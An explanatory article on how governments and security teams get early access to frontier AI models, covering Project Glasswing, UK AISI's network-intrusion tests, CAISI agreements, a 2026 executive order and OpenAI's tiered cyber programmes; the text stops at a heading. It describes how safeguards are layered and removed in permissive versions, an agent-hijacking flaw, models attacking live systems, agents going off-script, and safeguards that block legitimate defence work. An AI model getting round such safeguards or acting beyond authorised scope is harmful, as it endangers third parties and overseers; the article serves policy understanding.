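# Early access to frontier AI models for governments and cyber defenders

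## What early access is and what it is meant to offset

Early access to an AI model is permission to use or test it before it is generally available. AI companies grant it mainly to government institutes, which measure what a new model could do if misused, and to security teams, which use it to protect software and networks. The models involved are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Early access is possible because companies finish these models weeks or months before releasing them to the public, and some are never publicly released.

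In the best-known case, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The company said the model could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic did not plan to release it to the public. Through its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before others had a comparable tool. Outsiders had first learned of the model in March, when Anthropic inadvertently exposed a draft blog post warning of a coming wave of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access …*).

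### The argument behind it

Optimists about advanced AI often hold that many AI systems, held by many parties, will keep one another in check, and that AI will strengthen defence at least as much as attack. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies this view to an extreme scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a company loses control of an AI far more capable than any human, which then kills most of humanity, partly with engineered diseases. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that defenders do not need the best AI. He reasons that if the world's strongest AI can turn fields and forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against infection by then.

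Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, accepted much of this in the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular attack by careful preparation, but doubted that the rival would be close enough behind. He feared that defenders six months behind would probably lose, because the stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better with several companies within three months of the frontier. Tom Davidson replied in the same thread that a six-month lag seemed tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out anyway. The lag a defence can tolerate may well differ between air filters and software.

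Some lag is close to certain, because the strongest models are not on the market. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an essay by Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney, notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had achieved gold-medal results in the most prestigious mathematics competition and was still months from release. The difference between the best model a laboratory has and the best one the public can use is called the hidden frontier gap. Commercial incentives may widen it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes systems that automate scarce expertise, including AI research, as too valuable for a company to share with its competitors. Of 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories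 to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion, and several participants also named pressures toward release, such as the need for revenue.

So the checks that the optimists count on would run on weaker models than the ones they are supposed to check. Early access is one response, in which chosen defenders get the strong model first. Acharya and Delaney proposed this about seven months before Glasswing, so that security firms could patch flaws before attackers could use public models to exploit them. They called the interval an "adaptation buffer", a term from the policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* treats making good use of such buffers as more realistic than trying to stop capabilities from spreading. Her buffer runs from the first demonstration of a capability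 to its wide availability, while Acharya and Delaney's starts earlier, when the capability appears inside the company. OpenAI has since adopted the same reasoning, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a limited "defender's window".

How much early access helps a defender depends on the opponent. Glasswing is aimed at criminal groups, and a defender with Mythos Preview has a better tool than a group that has only public models. Against a laboratory that abuses its own models, or a model that escapes its developer's control, which is Kokotajlo's worry, the defender has only what the laboratory chose to share, while the laboratory may already be running the successor.

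### A flaw, from discovery to repair

Most early access so far has been for software security, and the field's terms are easiest to learn through a single example of a flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and is used in many firewalls.

When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD added this feature in 1998, with code that checked whether the end of each reported range was plausible but did not check the start. Byte positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap around to zero, and the code compared two positions by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result. If an attacker reports a start about 2³¹ positions away from the real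 data, the subtraction overflows, and the start is treated as both below the gap and above the last byte received, which should be impossible. The code then deletes the only entry in the list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes the computer.

The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone can abuse. For 27 years it was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability unknown to the software's developers. A message crafted to trigger the crash is an *exploit*, and the code change that removes the flaw is a *patch*. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and it also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new.

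Finders therefore usually follow *coordinated disclosure*, in which they report the flaw privately to the software's maintainer and publish the details only after a set period, commonly 90 days. Anthropic may wait up to 45 days longer. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw in a series of about a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. The maintainers had patched the flaw by the time of the announcement.

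*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the maintainer must patch it before anyone else rediscovers it, and turning the published patch into an exploit must take long enough for users to update. Cheap AI search makes all three harder to meet. An attacker with the same model can find the same flaw in the same week, so keeping it private between finder and maintainer no longer protects users much.

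### Why a shared model gives no head start

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the end, and cite fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes, as a precedent. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues are less confident about the transition, and think attackers could gain if laboratories release models carelessly.

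Landolt and colleagues model a mechanism behind that worry. A laboratory first decides who gets a new AI system and when, and then a defender and an attacker race over each vulnerability. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find it and then write, test and ship a patch. Each step has some probability κ of succeeding in each one-week round, so a step takes 1/κ weeks on average, and a chain of steps takes the sum of these averages. Adding up the step times implied by the rates given for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produces the following averages for a single flaw.

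| Who gets the new model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everybody at once | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Defenders can get ahead of attackers only if they have better access to a model. A general release speeds up both sides and leaves attackers further ahead, while withholding the model from everyone does not put defenders ahead either. *Differential access* means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The time during which defenders have a capability that attackers lack is their *head start*.

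Landolt and colleagues got the rates from a panel of five language-model personas that read benchmark results, so the rates are informed guesses, and the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact values. Even if the rates are accurate, the defender's lead in the last row is only a week and a half, while they assume that users need about nine weeks to install a patch everywhere after it ships.

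### Knowledge and use

Early access lets recipients learn what a model can do or put it to use. Landolt and colleagues mention one result of each kind for Mythos Preview. In a *pre-deployment evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion from beginning to end. The test gave the government advance knowledge of the model's abilities but didn't fix any vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities before any public release. This protected Firefox users, though it gave governments little idea of how the model would perform in an attack on a power grid.

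The American counterpart to UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Governments can use the models as well as test them. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA used the company's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions run, and fixes for all four are public.

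Early access also differs from access to a model with fewer restrictions. Laboratories put *safeguards* on their public models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that block certain outputs, monitoring use and checking accounts. These safeguards also get in the way of legitimate security work, so laboratories give some vetted customers a *permissive version* with fewer refusals, often of a model already on sale. These customers can do more than ordinary ones but see nothing of the hidden frontier gap. In practice the two arrangements overlap. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would move the Glasswing members into one tier of a wider programme that offers vetted professionals its most capable models with reduced blocking. A month later OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to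 The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

### Forerunners

The idea of controlling the order of access predates models that can hack. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse, releasing larger and larger versions until November. This staged release delayed full access but was not designed to put defenders ahead. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to a different method, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and controls who can use it, and for what, through an interface. Britain's AI Safety Institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. That August, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, made the first American testing agreements, arranging with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their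 major new models before and after release.

### What the reply needs

For early access to offset the advantage of whoever controls the strongest models, five things have to go right.

Early access has to cover the models that matter. A defender with an earlier unreleased model is better off than one with a public model, but outsiders can hardly tell how far it lags behind the laboratory's current best. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) singles out unreleased models at the absolute frontier as especially difficult to assess. A programme at one company also does nothing about a rival's model, or about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control.

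Early access also has to reach enough of the right defenders. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier with David Lie, calls it sensible to start with the largest vendors, whose widely used code resembles what the model trained on. Hospital devices, industrial control systems and regional banking software resemble it much less. An attacker who knows one of these fields can supply the expertise the model lacks, and the about fifty organisations with access cannot replace all the specialists who might defend that field.

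Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long. Schneier and Lie report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of the published Mythos examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. This suggests that the head start from early access was shorter than the announcement implied. It does not show that attackers had caught up, because reproducing a known finding is easier than making a new one.

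Early access also helps only if defenders fix the flaws they find. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, complained more broadly in the thread under Kokotajlo's post that people seldom build defences in advance merely because they could. The first measurements are more encouraging. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) finds that firms with Glasswing access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. However, these were large American technology firms with security staff that a hospital or a small open-source project does not have.

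Schneier and Lie object that a private company alone decides which infrastructure gets its defences first. A company that grants access can usually also withdraw it, so defenders who come to rely on a model that runs on someone else's servers could lose it during an attack, when they need it most.

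## How governments test and use models before release

Governments get access to unreleased models through agreements with the laboratories. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the earlier agreements as those signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, so CAISI now has agreements with five developers.

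*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), only outlines the terms. CAISI may test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unavailable to the public. NIST does not break the number down, so it is unclear how many tests came early enough to influence a release.

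### What the testers receive

The laboratory supplies a copy of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, which helps testers measure dangerous abilities. If a model with its normal safeguards fails to break into a test network, the testers cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or refused to use it. A skill the model refuses to use is still dangerous, because someone may steal the model or find a way around the refusals. To learn how well the safeguards hold, testers must test the model separately with them switched on.

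The copy a government tests is a *checkpoint*, the state of a model at one moment in its development. Developers often keep training the model afterwards, so the version customers get may differ from the one the government tested. UK AISI received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the second did better at hacking.

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. There, an agency could try a model on information it would not want to send to a company's servers, such as details of its own networks or methods it has seen foreign hackers use. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

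NIST gives no length for a test, but President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives a time limit for government access. The order told several departments to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", the defenders they choose in collaboration with the government.

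The length of this window was disputed. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* interprets the final 30-day window as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

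Government access can also reduce the time that defenders such as hospitals and software companies have with a model before its public release. If the laboratory keeps to a fixed release date, they lose a day of early access for each day that only the government has the model. In the model by Landolt and colleagues, defenders with exclusive access finish a patch only a week and a half before attackers have an exploit. A month's wait is long compared with that lead, unless the laboratory also postpones the public release.

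### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its method and results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The simpler tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

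These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first scouting the network to taking full control, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 under the same conditions.

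A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", includes equipment that controls industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed the simulation in April because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

UK AISI then tested the later checkpoint. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the checkpoint took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

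The rise from three to six successes is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because ten attempts are few. Two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons by chance alone. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

The simulations were also easier than many real targets. The networks had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive software, and models were not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The models also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to obtain. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access, but could not tell from these tests how it would perform against a well-defended network.

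In another respect, the results probably understate the danger. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expects it would get further with more tokens. An attacker with a larger budget could therefore draw out abilities that did not appear in the government's test.

UK AISI also tracks progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for the hardest hacking tasks that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. It is hard to tell how much better, because the test set contains only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Testers need harder tasks to measure further advances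 in the strongest models, and each new long task takes expert time to build and to calibrate against human performance.

### What a government gains from a test

A government that tests a model early learns about a threat before it becomes common. UK AISI used its results to urge organisations to install security updates, control who can reach their systems, configure them securely and keep full logs. It also referred them to a certification scheme run by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Security officers gave the same advice before Mythos Preview existed, but the evaluation made it more urgent because the test used weakly defended networks, the kind these measures would improve.

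In the United States, the order gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. Civilian federal agencies must follow CISA's binding directives, but hospitals and companies do not have to. The order instead offers them help, including access to covered models "where appropriate" for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

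Testing has also improved the models' safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company had an obvious interest in fixing these flaws, but a finding that called for a long delay would put more strain on the testing arrangement.

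Developers do not have to act on what the testers find. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, and under the order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. UK AISI also has no power to stop a release.

Testing a model on The Last Ones does not fix any real systems, because the weaknesses in it are deliberate. The American order comes closest to doing so through a clearinghouse under the Treasury, with the NSA and CISA. It will coordinate the search for vulnerabilities in real software, confirm the findings and help distribute patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily.

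### Is the American framework really voluntary?

Some critics think the American government has more power over releases than the order formally gives it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also describes it as de facto licensing. The government has other ways to hurt a company that does not cooperate. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* connects this case to the government's role in choosing trusted partners. It cites Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank,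 who warned that such moves could allow "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration.

The case shows that the government can punish a laboratory, but the dispute was not about a test result, and Anthropic announced its model anyway. It is hard to judge how much pressure the framework adds because the White House has kept it secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials said on 3 August they had finished it on time but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that much of the industry does not know which models are covered or who the trusted partners are. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing those partners. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according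 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, according to Conner.

Later measures have not added a general duty to submit models for testing. In September Trump and several AI companies signed an accord on internal controls. At a meeting with the White House task force on AI on 4 December, company representatives promised to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies organise these checks themselves. Several bills in Congress would require evaluations before release, but none had become law by late November, according to a review by the lawyer Jonathan Tam (in *United States*).

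UK AISI's access to models before release depends on the American government as well as on the companies. The American government had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI new models before release, but withdrew that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

### Staff, computing power and independence

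Government testers are small compared with the companies they examine. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has criticised the limits on government testers' staff and computing power. Computing power matters because it limits how long testers can let a model work, which affects the ability they measure, as the British results show.

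Cooperation partly makes up for the shortage. The laboratories give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards already reduced, so it doesn't have to build models or break their safeguards to measure what they can do. Through the taskforce, it can also draw on experts whom other agencies pay. But cooperation does less to keep the testing independent, because testers who rely on a company for the model and for information about it will find it hard to notice what the company leaves out.

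CAISI's position inside the government has also been unstable. In April 2026, its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only days when the White House asked him to resign. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that before Trump signed the executive order in June, White House officials told CAISI to take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* also reported that details of the agreements had disappeared from the department's website. After the signing, according to Hindustan Times, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued its evaluations internally.

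Five months later the center, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. Two former officials cited by AP said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others expect closeness to the president to bring it more influence and money.

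Secret assessments can help the agencies that receive them, but the halt in publication leaves other defenders, such as a hospital's security team, unable to plan around the results. Publishing everything would also be risky, because a detailed account of a successful attack would help attackers. UK AISI's reports suggest a middle course, since they give success rates, conditions and advice without instructions for an attack.

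OpenAI has argued for increasing CAISI's funding and preserving its role, although CAISI tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI may value CAISI's expertise, and it may also prefer a civilian tester to the security agencies. Analysts told the newspaper that companies could change their release plans if they feared national-security officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release.

### Security agencies as users

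The clearest documented case of a government agency using a laboratory's models on real systems comes from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which used them defensively to search for vulnerabilities in EU institutions' software. OpenAI itself reported this use.

The official documents describe plans for American agencies. The order directs CISA to make covered models available to agencies where appropriate, and gives the NSA a role in the clearinghouse that will look for vulnerabilities. Neither the order nor NIST names an agency that has already used an unreleased model in an operation, and taking part in a classified test does not show that an agency has done so. Agencies can also get strong models through the companies' own programmes for security teams.

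The American and British governments have begun to combine testing with operational security expertise. UK AISI works with the NCSC on advice to defenders. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for laboratories whose AI agents act without instructions during training or tests. The practices include strict limits on network access and ways to stop an agent quickly, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The NSA contributed through its Super Intelligence Security Center. This cooperation brings in people who know how real attacks work, but some of them belong to organisations that also carry out attacks.

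### Reporting a flaw or keeping it

The NSA protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. If it uses a new model to search a widely used operating system and finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, it can report the flaw to the maintainer, who patches it for everyone, including the foreign governments that the NSA spies on. Or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to collect intelligence, while American hospitals and companies that run the same system remain exposed.

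The best-known example of the harm this can do is a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly exploited for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's exploit and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry attack used the exploit to lock computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel appointments.

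The United States decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017. Representatives of several agencies weigh a flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations against how many systems it affects and how likely others are to find it. The rules favour disclosure in most cases. However, the NSA is the secretariat, most decisions are secret, and agreements with outside partners can restrict what the government may disclose. Britain has a similar procedure at GCHQ, its signals-intelligence agency. The NCSC, which advises British defenders, is part of GCHQ.

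AI changes both the benefit and the risk of keeping a software flaw secret. An agency with early access to a model may find many flaws in a few weeks. While rivals lack the model, the agency can expect less competition in exploiting them. Once the model or an equivalent spreads, others will find the same flaws sooner. In Landolt and colleagues' figures, the new model cuts an attacker's work on a flaw from about twelve weeks to seven. A secret flaw therefore loses much of its intelligence value and becomes more dangerous to the agency's own country.

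The case for reporting software flaws is strongest before a model's public release, when maintainers can still ship patches before new attackers get access to it. But a government agency also gives up the most by reporting them then. An agency that thinks only of its own operations may keep the flaws secret until its exclusive access ends, then report them too late for many users to update.

The executive order does not require agencies to report every flaw they find with a covered model. Its clearinghouse is supposed to find vulnerabilities and help distribute patches, which points towards disclosure, and placing it under the Treasury gives a say to a department that has banks to protect. The order also makes the government's access subject to "appropriate" requirements on use and nondisclosure, so a laboratory could try to insist that agencies use its model only for testing and defence.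 Whether the NSA may search for flaws for its own operations during the 30 days depends on those requirements, which the White House had not published by mid-October.

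## How security teams get models before the public

Under the June executive order, a laboratory can give a covered model to "other trusted partners" after the government's period of access. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been choosing such partners for months. Anthropic picked about fifty organisations and gave them a model that nobody else could buy. OpenAI took applications, admitted thousands of people, and mostly gave them versions of models already on sale that refused fewer requests. The programmes have since grown more alike. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described both companies as moving towards selective access, which lets them control their most capable hacking models and still earn money from them.

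Only Anthropic's original approach narrows the hidden frontier gap, because users of a permissive version of a public model are still as far behind the lab as other customers are.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All except JPMorganChase make or maintain software and equipment that many other organisations use. Anthropic said many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it announced the project on 7 April.

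Anthropic expected the partners to search source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and attack their own systems to find weaknesses (penetration testing). The more than 40 other organisations could scan open-source software as well as their own. Partners were to share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

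On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many came from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

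Anthropic chose the new members based on how much damage a successful attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large suppliers, whose patches protect every customer who installs them. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Such requirements protect the model as well as the member, because an intruder in the member's network might otherwise use the member's account to reach the model.

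Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than the two hundred members. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. Such safeguards would have to stop attackers without stopping defenders, who often make the same requests.

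A week later Anthropic announced a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. It avoided much of the difficulty by blocking *dual-use* security work, which is useful for both attack and defence, such as writing an exploit to test a patch. Glasswing members could do this work with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

In August, Anthropic began sharing the results of Mythos 5's work with more customers without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes direct access as the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. In the product Claude Security, a business customer selects a collection of its code, and Mythos 5 scans it in the background. The customer gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but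 cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. A person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is also building the model into security companies' products in the same way.

This design could reach hospitals and utilities without their own specialists, since they may already use such products. But attackers can also use a list of flaws, so the design is safe only if it limits customers to scanning their own code.

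### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals who verified their identity through an automated process met fewer obstacles in security work, and a limited number of organisations got more permissive models. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

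OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to decide who got access mostly through objective criteria and automated checks. It was more selective with its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it released first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI had trained this version of the public GPT-5.4 to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code.

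GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. The Hacker News (2026) dates its release to June. To explain the levels of access, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) includes an example with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites:

- The ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write an exploit for the flaw and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions.
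- GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but refused to use it against a live website.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack on the live website, and checked that it worked by breaking into a test server.

The third request is ordinary work for a penetration tester with the owner's permission and a crime without it. The request alone doesn't show whether the user has permission, so OpenAI checks the user. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in being more permissive, and did not expect the Cyber model to do better on every security test.

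By August, OpenAI was offering this access under the name Daybreak, in two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users a general-purpose model with looser safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue*, the name was at first an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was OpenAI's public flagship at the time. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI trained for security work, starting with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The gap between the tiers is large. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which OpenAI asked the models for risky help, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and the same model in Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

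Blue made so little difference because it removes only one of the two layers in OpenAI's safeguards. It removes the classifiers that screen requests outside the model, but leaves the refusals the model learned in training. OpenAI had to train a separate model to get rid of most of those refusals. Blue is still useful for everyday defence, where the classifiers often block legitimate work, but it gives little help to a team that needs exploits.

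GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model Red customers got, was willing to do far more than Sol in the completion test, but the two models' results on tests of skill were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits. On a harder version of that task, which used the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Sol did best under the standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also scored higher on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to the Cyber model's shorter, less detailed reports.

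### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI restricted access further for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, Astra became the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, this means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working exploits without human help. OpenAI planned to release Astra to the public with strong safeguards. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of "alpha testers" would be able to use the model for advanced security work at launch, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow.

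On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes it as an Astra model. On the same day, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer, according to Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026). This suggests that approval for the Red tier had not previously guaranteed access to the tier's main model.

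GPT-6 Cyber is more skilled than its public counterpart, as well as more permissive. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95% of the tasks on a test of remote attacks, while Astra in Daybreak Blue refused them all. Because of those refusals, the test reveals little about the models' relative skill. On a test of attacks on web applications, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the flaws and Astra found 32%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber does better on most security tasks even when Astra does not refuse.

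Because GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer requests, OpenAI trained it to keep to the systems its user is authorised to test. In OpenAI's tests, it stayed away from services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. This protects third parties only if users state the scope honestly, so OpenAI still has to check who they are.

### Governments as customers

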